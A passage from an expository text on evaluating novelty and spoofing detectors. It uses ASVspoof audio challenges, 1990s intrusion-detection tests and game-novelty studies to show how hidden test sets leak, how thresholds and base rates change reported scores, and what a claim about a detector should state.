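The test had 184,000 fake recordings but only five unknown algorithms, two of which were similar. An average over so few can hide a serious weakness. System D's 5.2% could come from a 26% error on one algorithm and no errors on the other four. Sahidullah and colleagues report that one unknown algorithm, S10, was a particular problem for detectors that used the phase of the sound waves. The averages are also optimistic, because the organisers calculated the equal error rate separately for each algorithm, using the ideal threshold for each, whereas a deployed detector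 has to use one threshold for all of them.

Later editions had more unknown algorithms. The 2019 test had 11, according to *Low-rank Adaptation Method for Wav2vec2-based Fake Audio Detection* (2023). *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 attacks in the latest test, none of which appears in the training or development data. But seven of the 16 are modifications of attacks from the development data, and the other nine come from six base systems. A perfect score on 16 independent kinds would give a bound of 17%, compared with 39% for six.

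*SpoofCeleb* (2024) grades its test attacks by how unfamiliar they are. Two are known, eight are partially unknown because they share a component or a general design with a known attack, and five are entirely unknown. One detector did better on the test data than on the validation data, even though the test included entirely unknown attacks. Hidden novelties can be easy, so a good score on them is more convincing if the testers also show that they were difficult.

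### How secrecy wears away

Developers can learn about hidden novelties from scores alone. Suppose a test has 20 hidden novelties, and a team submits 40 versions of a detector that each have a 50% chance of catching each one. If the results are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one version catches 15 or more. Reporting that version's score would exaggerate its true detection rate by at least 25 points, even though nobody on the team had seen a hidden novelty. Real versions resemble one another, which reduces the effect of luck, but developers can also use the scores to learn which changes help on this particular test.

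In ASVspoof 5, teams could submit four sets of results a day during a practice phase. The organisers scored these on only part of the test data to limit how far teams could tune their systems to the test. Each team then had a single attempt on the full test data, which included the part they had already been scored on.

Test data is no longer secret once it is published. More than 90 sites had downloaded some or all of the data from the 1998 intrusion test by the time Lippmann and colleagues reported on the 1999 one. A public database from MIT Lincoln Laboratory later included attacks that had counted as new in 1999. SAIL-ON's evaluators also released some of their hidden novelties between rounds.

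The most direct remedy is to write fresh novelties for each test, as the laboratory did in 1999. If detectors score lower on the fresh set, the new novelties may be harder, so the drop does not prove that developers had fitted their detectors to the old set. Testers can check by running an old, unchanged detector on both sets. If its score stays the same while newer detectors' scores fall, the newer ones had probably benefited from what their developers learnt about the old set.

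Wang and colleagues' results show why this check matters. Two detector designs that had done well in earlier ASVspoof challenges had equal error rates of 29% and 36% on ASVspoof 5. But the organisers had also switched from studio recordings to more varied ones and used stronger attacks, so the poor results don't measure how much less informative the older tests had become.

It also helps if the test novelties come from people who made none of the training or development novelties, since people who make several novelties tend to use the same tools. For ASVspoof 5, one group of contributors made the training attacks and another made both the development and the test attacks. Having a third group make the test attacks would have been stricter. The organisers did remove test speakers who also appeared in Librispeech, a public collection of recordings on which teams' pretrained models might have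 been trained.

A detector can also rely on traces of how the testers made their examples. In the 2015 data, silent passages helped detectors recognise fake speech, probably because the voice-generating software had replaced silence with noise. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) therefore tests detectors on hidden parts of the 2021 data from which the organisers had cut the passages without speech. In a game, a similar trace might be a longer loading time or an unusual file name in episodes that contain a novelty.

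### What a claim should state

A claim about a detector should describe the range of normal data in the test. Lippmann and colleagues attribute the low false-alarm rates in 1999 partly to light, steady traffic and to the three weeks of data participants had for tuning. A busier network with more varied traffic could produce many more false alarms.

The claim should also state who made the novelties and how. The people who made the test attacks for ASVspoof 5 could try them on stand-in detectors and adjust the attacks to work better. A miss on such an attack is therefore weaker evidence about how a detector handles accidental changes than about how it handles determined opponents. The claim should state what the developers knew about the categories and how many rounds of feedback they had received.

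The base rate belongs beside any precision figure, and so does the method of setting the threshold. Wang and colleagues scored each ASVspoof 5 system at the threshold that turned out best on the test data, and again at one fixed in advance. Their measure of cost was

cost = 1.9 × share of genuine recordings rejected + share of fake recordings accepted

Among the systems that could use outside data, the winner had a cost of 0.075 at its best threshold and 1.00 at the fixed one, where it accepted every recording, fake or genuine. The third-placed system's cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138. The organisers had encouraged teams to scale their scores to suit the fixed threshold, but scaling was not required and did not affect the ranking. The winner could probably have avoided most of this increase by scaling its scores, but readers could not have seen the problem from its ranking alone.

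A test must also state the unit of its false-alarm rate. The 1998 intrusion test had about 66,000 normal network sessions a day, so 10 false alarms a day is a false-positive rate of only 0.015% per session. Even at that rate, if the network suffered one attack a day, the detection rates from 1999 would give a precision of about 7% for old attacks and 2% for new ones.

Finally, a claim should include the result for each novelty, as *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) does for its attacks, with a measure of the novelty's difficulty or importance. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an Angry Birds object that looks normal but has a different weight or bounciness. If no bird can reach or move it, no agent can detect the change. The paper calculates the difficulty of each game level from its layout and physics, without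 using any agent's results, and the values agreed with how difficult human players found the levels. For their Prisoner's Dilemma novelties, Kejriwal and colleagues measured impact, the average change in score over all pairs of players. Either measure would help a reader tell a serious miss from one that was unavoidable or harmless.

Someone might summarise the Polycraft vision test by saying that the detector "recognises unknown novelties with 85% precision". A version that the evidence supports would be longer:

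Goel and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pictures of the normal game and tested it on 1,500 episodes of the pogo-stick task in Polycraft. About two-thirds of the episodes contained one of nine visual novelties, which a separate team had designed and kept secret from the agent's developers. The developers had set the detector's threshold beforehand to give 95% precision on novelties they knew. With at most one alarm counted per episode, the detector flagged 84.9% of the novel episodes and 29.5% of the normal ones, so 85.1% of its alarms were correct. If one episode in a hundred were novel, about 3% of its alarms would be correct at the same rates.

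This version still lacks a detection rate for each of the nine novelties. The detector could have averaged 84.9% by catching 95.5% of the episodes for each of eight novelties and none for the ninth.
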